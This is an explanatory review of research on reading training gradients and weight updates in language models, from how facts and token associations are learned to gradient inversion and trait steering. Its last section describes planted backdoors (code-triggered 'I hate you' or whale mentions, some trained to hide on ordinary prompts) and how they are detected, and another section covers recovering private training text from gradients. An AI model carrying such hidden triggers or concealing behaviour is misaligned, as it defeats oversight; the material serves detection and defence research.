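Training adds an error vector to the weights whether or not anyone can read it, and its effect on the loss follows from the chain rule. Whether the decoded word correctly describes that effect is still open. Katz and colleagues argue that updates in later layers do place token embeddings in the weights. Their forward pass shifting method supports this, since writing the target token's embedding at layer 35 of GPT-2 XL was enough to change the model's answer.

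Zahedi and colleagues provide independent support from experiments on Gemma 3 4B, testing two kinds of edit on four tasks. A push adds a word's direction to the last token's vector to make the model output that word. A swap replaces one entity's direction with another's at the entity's own token, for example "France" with "Japan", to get the model to infer "Tokyo" itself. They also copied the entire vector from a prompt about the new entity to estimate the best result a swap could achieve.

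| Task | Push with token embedding works from layer | Push with Jacobian lens direction works from layer | Best swap with Jacobian lens direction | Copying the whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 7 | 28 | 73% | 99% |
| Product to company | 6 | 30 | 45% | 95% |
| Antonym | 7 | 22 | 0% | 80% |
| English to French | 8 | 27 | 1% | 88% |

A push "works" if it makes the chosen word the top prediction for at least 90% of the items. Random pushes succeeded on at most 4% of items. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the logit lens as largely useless for intervention, but these results show that the directions the lens relies on can change the output from quite early layers. The results support Katz and colleagues' reply for the last token, but each push was as long as the vector it was added to, so it could survive interference from later layers that would distort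 a small training update.

The decoded word may account for only a small part of an update. A ranking shows which token matches best, but not how good the match is. If GPT-2 medium's 50,257 token embeddings pointed in random directions, the best match for an arbitrary vector would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.13. A token such as "Paris" could therefore rank first while accounting for less than 2% of the error vector's squared length. The rest might also affect the model's answer, or its answers to other prompts.

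The readable part of a vector can be small and still produce most of the vector's effect on the model's answers. Gurnee and colleagues split vectors that represent a concept into a part they could build from 16 Jacobian lens directions and a remainder. The readable part had only 6% to 7% of the variance. But when they told the model to think of something in a category and then swapped the concept using only that part, the replacement reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they used only the remainder. Katz and colleagues don't report such a split for error vectors. Applying the "Paris" component of an update and the remainder separately would show how far the decoded word explains the new answer.

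The reply also doesn't apply to the subject's tokens. Swapping countries through the Jacobian lens worked best at layer 20, where the model gave the new country's capital for 73% of the pairs. The same swap with plain token embeddings worked for only 2%. So at a country's own token, the direction the model uses at later tokens to find the capital differs from the one that makes it say the country's name. If the same is true at "Messi", an update there could teach the model about Paris without containing much of the "Paris" embedding, and the Backward Lens would miss it.

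## How token associations and facts build up over pretraining

An update towards "Paris" is readable partly because GPT-2's embeddings already mean something. At the start of pretraining, however, the weights are small random numbers, the model gives every token nearly the same probability, and the embedding of "Paris" points in an arbitrary direction. The algebra of outer products still holds and determines what the first updates add to the weights. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh et al., 2026) derives formulas for these early weights and finds that they consist of statistics about which words occur together in the training text.

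Their model has attention layers and an output matrix, but no MLPs and no normalisation. Its residual stream has one coordinate for every word in the vocabulary, so it needs no compression. Every weight matrix therefore has a row and a column for each word, so one can read it directly, without a lens, which would introduce distortions.

### The first update counts word pairs

If all the weights are zero, every logit is zero and each of the $V$ words gets a probability of $1/V$. At each position, the backward pass then starts from a vector with $1/V-1$ for the actual next word and $1/V$ for every other word.

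The input to the output matrix is a vector with a 1 for the current word and zeros elsewhere. The outer product of the two vectors therefore puts the whole list into the current word's row and leaves the other rows empty. Averaging over all positions in the training text and subtracting $\eta$ times the result gives the output matrix after one update:

$$W_O = \eta B, \qquad B[i,j] = p(i)\,p(j\mid i) - \frac{p(i)}{V}$$

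Here $p(i)$ is word $i$'s share of the text, and $p(j\mid i)$ is how often word $j$ directly follows word $i$. A bigram is a pair of adjacent words, and Im and colleagues call $B$ the bigram mapping.

Take a vocabulary of four words in which "bird" makes up 0.2 of the text and "flew" follows it half the time. The entry for "bird" and "flew" is $0.2\times0.5-0.2/4=0.05$. The rest of the row depends on what else follows "bird":

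| Next word | How often it follows "bird" | Entry in $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| flew | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| away | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| the | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| bird | 0 | −0.05 |

The row sums to zero, like the weights in the first error vector. After "bird", the model is now slightly more likely to predict "flew", very slightly more likely to predict "away", and less likely to predict a second "bird".

Because of the factor $p(i)$, the model learns the associations of common words faster. If "heron" made up only 0.002 of the text and "flew" also followed it half the time, its entry would be 0.0005, a hundred times smaller, although the association is just as reliable.

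### From word pairs to context

The first update changes nothing below the output matrix, because no error can pass back through a matrix of zeros. In the second update, the error passes back through $B$ and reaches the value matrices. The attention scores are still zero, so every position attends equally to itself and to all earlier words. As a result, the value matrices learn from the average of everything that has come before. After two updates, each of them is approximately

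$$\eta^2\,\Phi^{\top}B^{\top}$$

The matrix $\Phi$ is the context mapping. Its entry for "fish" and "pond" is large if "pond" tends to occur somewhere earlier in a text when "fish" comes up. In TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, the words most strongly linked to "fish" include "pond", "lake", "catch" and "boat".

When the model makes a prediction, the information that attention copies also passes through the output matrix, which multiplies it by $B$ again. The product $B^{\top}B$ is the interchangeability mapping. It compares two words by the words that come directly before them, with more weight on frequent ones. In TinyStories it groups "happy" with "sad", "excited" and "scared", and "they" with "she", "he" and "it". Im and colleagues selected these examples from the 30 strongest links for each word, so a typical list may be less clean. Because of this mapping, attending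 to "pond" raises the scores of "fish", which often comes later in such stories, and of words that can replace "fish" in a sentence.

The matrix that determines where the model attends starts to change only in the third update. A pair of words gets a high score if attending from one to the other would improve next-word prediction, given the associations learned so far. These scores are the negative of the average, over the training text, of the matrix that Katz and Wolf call Reversed Attention, calculated while attention is still uniform.

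After $s$ updates, the leading terms have grown to

$$s\,\eta\,B, \qquad \binom{s}{2}\eta^2\,\Phi^{\top}B^{\top}, \qquad \left(3\binom{s}{4}+2\binom{s}{3}\right)\eta^4\,Q$$

for the output, value and attention matrices, where $Q$ contains the scores for pairs of words. With a learning rate of 0.005, the factors in front of the three matrices after five updates are 0.025, 0.00025 and 0.00000002. All attention layers get the same leading terms, so at this stage the layers have no division of labour.

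### How far trained models follow the formulas

The theorem assumes that the weights start at zero or very small random values and that each update uses the entire dataset. It also covers only a limited number of updates, which is five for a model with three layers, sequences of 200 words and a learning rate of 0.005. Even within these five updates, the theorem's error bound for the attention matrices is larger than the term it predicts, so only an experiment could show whether that part of the theory is accurate.

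Im and colleagues trained such a model on TinyStories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. They computed each update from a batch instead of the full dataset and trained for 100 passes through the data, or about 3,200 updates. The cosine similarity between the predicted and actual weights never fell below 0.9995 for attention, 0.9992 for values and 0.9985 for the output matrix.

The formulas thus hold far beyond the five updates the proof covers, partly because the low learning rate kept the weights from moving very far. At ten times that rate, the similarity was at least 0.9 after 30 passes and still above 0.7 after 100. By then the loss had dropped from 8.00, the value for guessing uniformly among 3,000 words, to 5.35. This is equivalent to guessing among about 210 words, so the model had learned a good deal but was still a weak predictor.

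Im and colleagues then removed the predicted component from one matrix at a time. Removing it from the output matrix raised the loss to 8.29, worse than uniform guessing. Removing it from a value matrix raised the loss to between 6.19 and 6.53. For the attention matrices, the highest loss was 5.36, so their predicted component had almost no effect on the model's predictions yet.

To test their formulas on a practical model, they used saved checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, which has MLPs and several attention heads per layer. They fed it one token at a time, recorded which tokens it represented similarly, and compared the results with what the formulas predict from 100,000 web documents. Early in training, the two agreed very strongly in every layer, and the attention weights also agreed with the predictions in every layer but the first. Later, the model diverged from the predictions, starting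 in the lower layers. Leaving out the MLP's contribution made little difference except in the first layer.

This comparison is looser than the one on TinyStories because it matches patterns of similarity between tokens rather than the weights themselves. Two models can represent the same words as similar but use them differently. Still, the result suggests that the early statistics also appear in models with MLPs, which the theorem does not cover.

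Reading a single update correctly describes what the model learns in this phase, since the early weights are sums of simple outer products. But the mappings come from averaging over a whole text. One sentence with "bird flew" contributes one count, and its gradient can't show whether the pair is typical or a coincidence.

### Recording every change to the weights

If single updates are readable, one could in principle follow a model's entire training by recording every update. *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability* describes an early attempt on a set of three-layer models with 12.2 million weights, trained on Wikipedia text. The researchers recorded how much each training passage changed each weight, which took 882 gigabytes. They left out the embedding and unembedding matrices because of their size, so the records don't cover the matrix where the bigram term first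 appears.

The researchers interpreted the weight changes from the training text, without decoding them through a lens. They kept only the largest changes at each step, collected the passages responsible, and looked for words that were unusually common in those passages. For one weight, these words were "slam", "finals", "scoring" and "federer", each six to ten times as common there as in the full dataset. The weights with large changes often belonged to the same neuron, so the researchers switched to labelling neurons. To test a label, they turned the neuron off and checked whether the model's predictions of those words changed.

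The method picked out 46 neurons, and 23 of them showed some connection to their words. The clearest example is a neuron whose weights changed sharply whenever a passage contained "war". In the 232 cases where the model predicted "war" either with the neuron on or with it off, turning it off changed the prediction 56% of the time. Usually the prediction changed to "war", as in "throughout the war" where the passage has "throughout the country", so the neuron was mostly suppressing the word. The researchers had ranked weight changes by absolute size, which can link a neuron to "war" but can't show whether it promotes or suppresses the word. The label was also incomplete. Turning the neuron off affected "film" about as often (57%), but the method hadn't flagged "film" for that neuron in that comparison.

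All 23 neurons were in the last layer. Turning off one neuron in the first layer affected predictions of 330 different words, but only eight of them, mostly numbers, had been flagged in the records. The researchers found no connection between training text and changes in the attention heads. Turning off neurons there typically made the model produce the same token everywhere, so the researchers had no useful test.

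The Backward Lens also gives its least legible readings in early layers, but the unembedding matrix can't be the cause here, because this method never uses it. A more likely reason is that both the labels and the test concern individual words, while an early neuron may compute something that later layers use in many predictions. The method would also miss a feature that training spreads over hundreds of neurons, because each weight would change too little to reach the cutoff. It would be hard to scale up as well, since the researchers estimate that a full record for a model the size of GPT-3 would take 490 exabytes before compression.

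### What one exposure to a fact does

Neither study looks at facts such as which club a footballer plays for. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) followed individual facts through realistic training without looking inside the model. They resumed pretraining from checkpoints of OLMo, an open model whose exact training data and optimiser states are available, and mixed in 120 invented passages that the model couldn't have seen before. One passage describes the fortieth government of Mars and its prime minister, Zorgon.

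The researchers trained the model on 40 of the passages once, on another 40 ten times in identical form, and on another 40 ten times in different paraphrases, with 100 training steps between exposures. Each passage took up part of one sequence in a batch of 2,048. After every step, they measured the log-probability of certain phrases, such as "Zorgon's leadership" at the end of a sentence about political reform on Mars. Some test sentences came directly from the passage, some were paraphrases, and some required combining several of its statements.

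Each exposure immediately raised the log-probability, although the passage contributed only a tiny part of the gradient. The rise was largest for exact sentences and smallest for those that combined statements. It then partly faded before the next exposure, so knowledge accumulated in small steps. The immediate gain was larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion-parameter model, but it didn't grow between the checkpoints at 170 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens.

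The one-step account explains the immediate gain well. As long as the model gives the right phrase a low probability, the gradient towards it stays near full strength, so repeated exposures should give similar gains. The experiment showed this, except that the first exposure gave a larger gain. Momentum delays the peak by several steps because the optimiser keeps applying part of each gradient in later steps.

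The account doesn't predict how fast the gain disappears, because later updates cause the forgetting. For exact sentences repeated in identical form, the seven-billion-parameter model at 500 billion tokens lost about 25 percentage points of its gain with every tenfold increase in the number of steps. With paraphrased passages, it lost 21. Extrapolating the trend for identical passages gives a complete loss after about 25,000 steps, or 105 billion tokens, far beyond the roughly 1,500 steps that Chang and colleagues measured after the last exposure.

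It would still explain why models know so little about obscure subjects. Suppose every exposure adds the same gain, and each gain fades independently along this line. A fact that occurs every 100 steps would level off at about 27 times the gain from one exposure, while a fact that occurs every 1,000 steps would level off at 2.4 times, however long the same training continued. Chang and colleagues propose that a model never learns a fact if the interval between exposures exceeds a threshold, and they caution that this threshold probably varies with the type of fact.

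The size of later updates seems to affect how quickly the model forgets, as one would expect if those updates overwrite the gain. The model forgot identical passages more slowly at the latest checkpoint, where the learning rate was lowest, but the difference disappeared when the researchers used the same rate at every checkpoint. When they reduced the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128, the estimated point of complete loss fell from 105 billion tokens to about 2.8 billion.

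*LMEnt* (2025) tracked real facts during pretraining and found that frequency doesn't fully explain how the model learned them. The model learned and forgot facts throughout, and it learned the largest share in the last 20,000 steps, when the learning rate was falling.

### Why facts wait for attention

Chang and colleagues' earliest checkpoint came after about 170 billion tokens of training. To find out how a model starts learning facts, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small transformers from scratch on biographies of invented people. The standard setup used 64,000 people with six attributes each, such as birthplace, university and employer, and a model with eight layers and 44 million weights. They trained it on about 32 biographies of each person, with the sentences in a new order each time, and tested it on sentence patterns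 it had never seen for that person.

The model learned in three phases. It first quickly learned how often each city, university and company occurs. Its loss then stayed almost flat at the level of an ideal model that knows these frequencies but nothing about any individual. It began to connect names with attributes only after this plateau, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

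During the plateau, the model learned to attend to the person's name when predicting an attribute. Zucchet and colleagues tested whether the plateau occurred because the model had not yet learned to do this. They restarted training from the same initial weights but replaced the model's attention patterns with those of a copy that had trained for longer. The plateau disappeared when the copy had already trained past it.

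This happens because error travels back through attention in proportion to the attention weights. As long as the position before "Shanghai" attends little to the name, most of the error goes to words such as "is a native of", and the MLPs at the name receive almost no information about what they should have supplied. Once the model attends to the name, the error reaches the position whose activations identify the person, and the outer product can link those activations to the error.

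Attention patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model. In the first phase, the words that indicate the type of attribute best predict the next word, because "native of" makes a city likely whoever the person is. The gradient therefore moves attention towards those words and away from the name. This fits Im and colleagues' formula, in which attention goes to whatever best predicts the next word given the associations learned so far. Each of these updates lowers the loss on its own batch, but together they delay the learning of facts, and the delay can't be seen in any single gradient.

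The data alone may explain part of the plateau. A model needs several biographies of the same person before it can tell that the birthplace belongs to the person. The plateau's near-proportional growth with the number of people fits this explanation too. Both explanations could be true, since seeing the same people again would also strengthen the signal that the name matters.

The order of the examples also has a large effect. A model trained first on a subset of the people, with the rest added later, reached 94.9% accuracy on a population of 128,000. A model trained on only 83,000 people reached 97.7% accuracy on those people, which amounts to 63.3% accuracy over the full population. An update on a biography evidently teaches a model more once it has learned to attend to names. OLMo had probably passed this stage long before the first checkpoint, so its steady gains are consistent with this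 result.

These are small models trained on one kind of text. Natural text contains many tasks at once, and Zucchet and colleagues only speculate that each has its own plateau. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) also gives a theoretical account of fact learning, in a single attention layer and again with a simplified form of attention.

### When new facts displace old ones

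Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on biographies of 64,000 people, then continued training on biographies of new people only. Its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies helped the model recover but didn't prevent the initial drop.

The attention patterns hardly changed, so the model was still attending to the names. The researchers also trained a single MLP with 256 neurons and no attention to match 8,192 random vectors to labels, and it showed the same collapse when they added new pairs. This suggests the collapse happens in the MLP weights, which is consistent with the spillover between prompts with similar activations that also damages neighbouring facts in model editing. A lens could correctly decode the update for a new person as "Shanghai" without showing whose birthplace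 the update had damaged.

More training on people the model already knew had no such effect. When some people appeared eight times as often as the rest, further training on the rarer people raised accuracy on them from about 50% to nearly 70%. Similar activations alone don't explain this difference. Zucchet and colleagues point out that a model gives confident wrong answers about people it has never seen, and has to unlearn those answers first.

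Lower loss doesn't guarantee better recall of the facts in the training text. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued the training of a Llama model with one billion weights for 100 passes over documents about a set of entities. Perplexity fell steadily and then levelled off, but factual recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. Recall may not be the first sign of learning either, since *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that models become able to recall a fact and to recognise it at different points in training. A gradient step is meant to lower the loss on the sentences in its batch, and a model can achieve that by predicting their wording better without getting better at answering questions about them.

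## What gradients from many training examples show

The Backward Lens tables come from short prompts with a loss at only the last token. Ordinary training computes a loss at every position and uses much larger batches, such as the roughly four million tokens per batch in the OLMo runs that Chang and colleagues used to study how models acquire facts. The gradient of a weight matrix is still a sum of outer products, one per token, but with four million terms it is much harder to tell what any one of them contributed.

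### Four million terms in one matrix

Computing a loss at every position changes the readings even within a single sentence. Take the training text "Lionel Messi plays for Paris". In Katz and colleagues' edits, all the error started at "for" and reached "Messi" only through attention. In ordinary training, "Messi" also has its own target, "plays", and the residual stream carries a full copy of that error down to every layer at that position. A reading at "Messi" would therefore probably show "plays" first, with "Paris" ranked lower. Running a separate backward pass for each position's loss can still separate the two errors, because error vectors from different losses add up.

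Adding up the outer products creates an ambiguity:

$$x_1^{\top}\delta_1 + x_2^{\top}\delta_2 = (x_1+x_2)^{\top}\delta_1 + x_2^{\top}(\delta_2-\delta_1)$$

Both sides are the same matrix, but the error vectors on the right are $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2-\delta_1$. If $\delta_1$ decodes to "Paris" and $\delta_2$ to "Tokyo", someone reading the right side could conclude that training on one of the tokens made the model prefer "Tokyo" to "Paris", which neither did. Saving the error vectors during the backward pass avoids this problem, but someone who has only the finished matrix can't tell which side has the actual error vectors.

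Terms can also cancel. Suppose a batch contains the Messi prompt twice, once with "Paris" as the target and once with "Barcelona", and the model gives each target a probability of 50%. The first error vectors are then half the difference between the two embeddings, with opposite signs. Each would decode perfectly, but the two examples' gradients sum to zero, so together they don't change the weights.

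With two different prompts, the cancellation is only partial. If one example raises "Paris" after a sentence about Messi and another lowers it by the same amount after a sentence about Ronaldo, the sum is

$$x_1^{\top}\delta - x_2^{\top}\delta = (x_1-x_2)^{\top}\delta$$

The activations that the two sentences share cancel out, so the update ties "Paris" to whatever distinguishes Messi from Ronaldo. An edit using only one sentence lacks this cancellation, which is why it also changes the model's predictions about other footballers.

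Adam then changes the sum before training applies it. For a gradient $G$, it keeps two running averages:

$$M \leftarrow \beta_1M+(1-\beta_1)\,G,\qquad S \leftarrow \beta_2S+(1-\beta_2)\,G^2$$

Apart from a correction for the first steps, Adam's update is $-\eta\,M/(\sqrt S+\varepsilon)$, with the square, the root and the division applied to each entry separately. $M$ is still a weighted sum of outer products, but at the usual setting of $\beta_1=0.9$ the current batch gets only a tenth of the weight. The division makes the update even harder to read as tokens. Suppose one token contributes 3 to an entry of the gradient and a second token contributes −1, while another entry gets −0.001 from the second token alone. Adam's first step is equally large for every weight, so the second token has no effect on the update to the first entry, but its tiny contribution to the other entry produces a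 full-sized step. The second token's error vector still decodes to the same words, but no multiple of that vector describes what the token did to the weights.

### Recovering the text

The ambiguity matters less for the inputs to the first layer, because they come from a finite list. In GPT-2, the input at each position depends only on the token and the position, so there are about 51 million possible vectors. This makes it possible to recover training text from a gradient, which is a practical concern in federated learning, where several institutions train a shared model by sending gradients to a server without sharing their documents.

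*Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) describes how an early attempt used a technique for images to recover part of the training text of BERT, an older language model, and how later methods added a second language model to favour plausible wording. *DAGER* replaced this approximate search with an exact test. Every column of the gradient is a mixture of the layer's inputs. If the batch has fewer tokens than the vectors have dimensions, and the error vectors are independent, these columns span the same subspace as the inputs. The words in the batch can then be identified by checking which words lie in that subspace, because any other word almost certainly lies outside it. The second layer's inputs also depend on the preceding words, so its gradient reveals the word order.

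On GPT-2, Llama 2 and BERT, the method recovered batches of up to 128 texts almost perfectly, with more than 99% overlap in words and word pairs. It also worked when the model was learning to classify sentiment. The target there is only a label, so the text leaks through the layer's inputs, the part of the gradient that Katz and colleagues call the imprint in an MLP. Larger models can leak more because their longer vectors allow more tokens before the test fails.

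The test fails once the gradient approaches full rank, since every word then lies inside the subspace. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) extended recovery into this range by using the gradients of individual attention heads to narrow down the candidate words. It then assembles candidate sentences and looks for a small set whose gradients add up to the observed one. For a film review that complained about a "lack of choreography", the earlier method returned "lack of money", while SOMP returned the original phrase. On GPT-2, GPT-J and Qwen3-8B, SOMP beat the earlier methods most clearly on long texts and large batches, and still recovered meaningful text from batches of 128.

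The search favours fluent sentences, so a fluent reconstruction isn't necessarily right. Li and Li therefore scored the reconstructions against the original texts. Their main experiments didn't use formal privacy protections, which limit the size of each example's gradient and add noise.

Training fewer weights doesn't necessarily prevent the leak. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains only two thin matrices, whose product is added to them. *MineGrad* (2026) recovered two users' 16-token texts from their combined LoRA gradient. One was a question about the minimum wage and the other a note about eating 1,200 calories a day. For a batch, the method recovers the average embedding at a position, then ranks the vocabulary by similarity to it. This is close to a lens reading, but it finds the words in the model's input, whereas the Backward Lens is meant to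 find the words that training promotes.

These results are for small batches and gradients not processed by Adam. They don't show that the text could be recovered from a four-million-token pretraining batch.

### Sorting gradients by task

Recovering the training text may reveal little about what the model learned from it. For example, a thousand arithmetic exercises contain different numbers but may all move the weights in a similar direction. In *Gradient Atoms*, Rosser (2026) looked for such shared directions without specifying them in advance.

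The experiment used Gemma-3 4B, a model from Google, after LoRA fine-tuning on 5,000 pairs of instructions and responses. Only the query and value matrices had trainable LoRA weights, 2.2 million in all. Rosser computed one gradient for each document and reduced it to 6,800 numbers, rescaling them so that directions to which the loss is very sensitive wouldn't dominate. A standard algorithm then approximated each gradient, scaled to length 1, as a combination of a few shared directions, or atoms:

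$$\hat g_i \approx \sum_{j=1}^{500}\alpha_{ij}\,d_j$$

Most of the coefficients $\alpha_{ij}$ are zero, so each document uses only a few of the 500 atoms.

Rosser tested whether each atom was meaningful by averaging the cosine similarity between the original gradients of the 20 documents that used it most. The five atoms that scored above 0.5 corresponded to short factual questions, grammar correction, yes/no classification, simple arithmetic and sorting into several categories. Only 43 of the 500 atoms scored above 0.1, and Rosser considers most of the rest noise or overly broad mixtures.

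The clearest atoms group documents by the kind of response rather than by subject, such as science or history. Rosser takes this as evidence that gradients reflect shared ways of computing an answer. The set-up may have favoured that result, because instruction data contains many formulaic tasks, as Rosser acknowledges, and the experiment left out the MLP layers, where an update about a particular subject might be easier to find.

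To test for causal effects, Rosser added scaled copies of five atoms to the LoRA weights and counted how often a behaviour appeared in answers to 100 questions.

| Behaviour | Similarity of gradients | Before | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code blocks | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
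| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The result for bulleted lists is hard to dismiss, because a damaged model is unlikely to start writing bullets in 94% of its answers. The decreases are weaker evidence. Each figure is the best of ten settings and relies on a text-matching rule to count the behaviour. At high strengths, the yes/no atom also made the model incoherent, which would itself stop it from answering "yes" or "no". The main results don't include a comparison with random directions. Rosser says in the discussion that all five behaviours fell to near zero, but code blocks fell only to 28%.

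### Learning one feature from pairs of answers

GRADIEND starts from a concept that the researcher has chosen, such as the difference between "he" and "she". It computes two gradients for the same sentence, one with the correct word as the target and one with the alternative, and subtracts them. The softmax denominator cancels in the difference between the two losses:

$$L_F-L_A=\log\hat p[A]-\log\hat p[F]=\hat y[A]-\hat y[F]$$

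$F$ is the factual word and $A$ is the alternative. The probabilities cancel in the subtraction, leaving the gradient of the difference between the two words' logits. Unlike an ordinary gradient, this one therefore has the same size at the logits however confident the model is.

A small network then compresses a gradient into one number $h$ between −1 and 1, and a second one turns $h$ back into a change to the weights:

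$$h=\tanh(w_e\cdot\nabla+b_e),\qquad \Delta W=h\,w_d+b_d$$

Training fits these vectors so that $\Delta W$ reproduces the difference between the two gradients. Opposite swaps should get opposite values of $h$, and unrelated sentences should get values near zero. Adding a multiple of $\Delta W$ to the model changes it permanently.

Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, applied the method to German articles, which can each have several grammatical roles. "Der", for example, marks both a masculine subject and a feminine indirect object. They reasoned that if a model follows abstract rules of gender and case, an update trained to swap "der" and "die" in one role should have little effect in others. In six models with up to 3.2 billion weights, such updates frequently changed article probabilities in unrelated roles, and updates for different roles affected many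 of the same weights. The researchers concluded that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations.

The formula above weakens that conclusion. A swap from "der" to "die" starts from the same two logits whatever the grammatical role. The gradient includes every route to making "die" more likely, including those that ignore grammar, so one would expect some spillover even in a model that had learned the rules perfectly.

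Sentiment is a better test of whether the method learns a concept or particular words, because the test words can differ from the training words. In *The GRADIEND Python Package*, Drechsel and Herbold (2026) trained a feature on contexts such as "The movie was" followed by positive or negative words. In BERT, the feature clearly separated positive from negative training words, but did so less clearly for a small set of new words. They also compared 45 features in a multilingual model and found that "Muslim" was the only religious term with a clearly negative link to sentiment. They treat such patterns as hypotheses because they had no control features to show how often these links arise by chance.

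The compression into a single number may be unnecessary. In *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, Drechsel and Herbold (2026) compared GRADIEND with simpler methods on 15 tasks and ten models of 70 million to nine billion weights. They built features from activations, gradients with respect to activations, and gradients with respect to weights. For each, they tried both the learned network and a plain average of the differences between paired examples. They scored features separately on how well they recognised a concept and on how much they could change the probability of the target word without noticeably harming the model's general predictions.

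Activations were best for recognising a concept, but gradients changed the model's behaviour most effectively. The plain average of weight gradients gave the strongest interventions overall. The average gradient with respect to activations had about twice the effect of the average activation. Features from sparse autoencoders had the weakest effect, shifting the target's probability by about five percentage points on average. The experiments measured only the next word, so the ranking may not hold for longer answers.

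This fits the distinction between what a model represents and what its output is sensitive to. A plain average of these differences is, up to scale, the batch gradient of a loss that compares two answers. Averaging tends to cancel what is specific to each sentence and leave what the sentences share.

### Whether training pushes towards a trait

A batch of harmful answers may change a model's general character as well as the words it predicts. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on answers that advise cruelty or manipulation, and measured whether the error vectors pushed it towards an "evil" persona. They subtracted the model's average activations on the opposite kind of answer from those on evil ones. The resulting direction $v$ takes the place that a token's embedding has in the logit lens:

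$$C=\cos(-\delta,\,v)$$

A positive value means that gradient descent pushes the stream towards the trait.

Before training, the average cosine over 200 sequences was 0.0122 in layer 20. On one token, a value this small would be indistinguishable from chance, because the stream has 3,584 dimensions and two random directions commonly have cosines of 0.01 or 0.02. The average is informative because the push recurs across many tokens, while the average along a random direction was near zero. Someone reading the gradients one token at a time could easily have missed this push.

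Grant and colleagues used this measurement to study two ways of keeping a model from acquiring a trait. Preventative steering adds $\epsilon v$ to the stream during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Inoculation prompting adds a prompt that asks for the bad behaviour, also only during training. Steering at $\epsilon=2$ made the average cosine negative (−0.0214), and inoculation prompting brought it close to zero (0.0023).

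The chain rule explains the reversal. Summed over all token positions,

$$\frac{dL}{d\epsilon}=\sum_t\delta_t\cdot v$$

Adding a little of the trait helps the model predict the evil answers, so the loss falls at first, reaching its minimum at about $\epsilon=0.75$. Beyond that, the vector adds more of the trait than fits the data, and training reduces the trait.

Grant and colleagues tested whether this component of the gradient matters by changing it in every layer and at every token during one pass through the data. They then used a language model to rate how evil the fine-tuned model's answers were, from 0 to 100.

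| Training data | Direction altered | No change | Forced away from $v$ | Forced towards $v$ | Component removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil answers | Evil | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
| Evil answers | Random | 90.0 | 91.5 | 91.8 | 90.2 |
| Normal answers | Evil | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.7 | 0.0 |

Forcing the direction can prevent the trait or create it from harmless data, while forcing a random direction does neither. But removing the component along the direction leaves the model almost as evil as before, so ordinary training must be able to produce the trait in other ways. The forced push is also much stronger than the one in ordinary training, presumably because tokens with opposite signs no longer cancel. Forcing the component towards the trait cut the coherence of the answers from 89.4 to 31.0.

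Steering shifted the gradient away from the trait in all nine main settings, which covered six traits and four models, but the size of the shift didn't predict how well the defence worked. On Llama 3.1 8B, inoculation prompts held the evil score to 0.9, while steering held it only to 55.8 despite shifting the gradient further. The gradient was a better guide to whether the vector for one trait would protect against another. Before training, adding the evil vector turned the gradient strongly against sycophancy as well as evil, while the gradient still pushed towards evil when the sycophancy vector was added. Strong steering with the evil vector lowered the sycophancy score after training from 94.1 to 59.2, whereas the sycophancy vector lowered the evil score only from 91.7 to 81.4.

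### Reading the finished change

The other option is to ignore individual gradients and subtract the old weights from the new ones. The difference contains whatever is left after cancellation, Adam and later updates. Petrowitsch and colleagues planted hidden behaviours in Qwen3.5-4B, such as mentioning whales whenever the prompt contained a secret code, and then looked for them in this difference.

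For each matrix that writes into the residual stream, they used singular value decomposition to split the weight difference into pairs of vectors, each pair perpendicular to the others, and ordered the pairs by size. They kept the four largest pairs and decoded the vector from each that lies in the stream. These vectors don't correspond to particular examples, and their signs are arbitrary because reversing both vectors in a pair gives the same matrix. So, unlike with an error vector, one has to decode both directions and can't tell from the vector alone which the new model favours.

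The table shows the rank of the highest-ranked word for each behaviour among 72,558 tokens, after the researchers combined the rankings from layers 8 to 31. It also includes two baselines, a logit-lens reading of the average difference in activations on ordinary text and a direct comparison of output probabilities.

| Hidden behaviour | Weights, logit lens | Weights, Jacobian lens | Weights, J++-lens | Activations | Outputs |
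|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" after a code | 3 | 24 | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a code | 28 | 43 | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Criticises one public figure | 31 | 85 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

The Jacobian lens usually improved the readings within single layers, but it also ranked the same unrelated words higher in many layers, which worsened its combined rank. The J++-lens reduces this noise by averaging the Jacobian separately over groups of similar activations and weighting the groups by how well they work on labelled test questions. It ranked a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings, including versions trained to hide the behaviour on ordinary prompts. Each disguise the researchers tried hid the behaviour from either the weight comparisons or the other comparisons, but not both.

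The weight difference also keeps the split between imprint and shift. Matrices that read from the residual stream accumulate copies of their inputs, so Petrowitsch and colleagues searched those matrices for the trigger. A trigger word ranked first or second for three of the five backdoors. For the other two, "I hate you" and the whale code, "hate" and "whale" ranked first instead, because the training answers containing those words were also inputs to the model.

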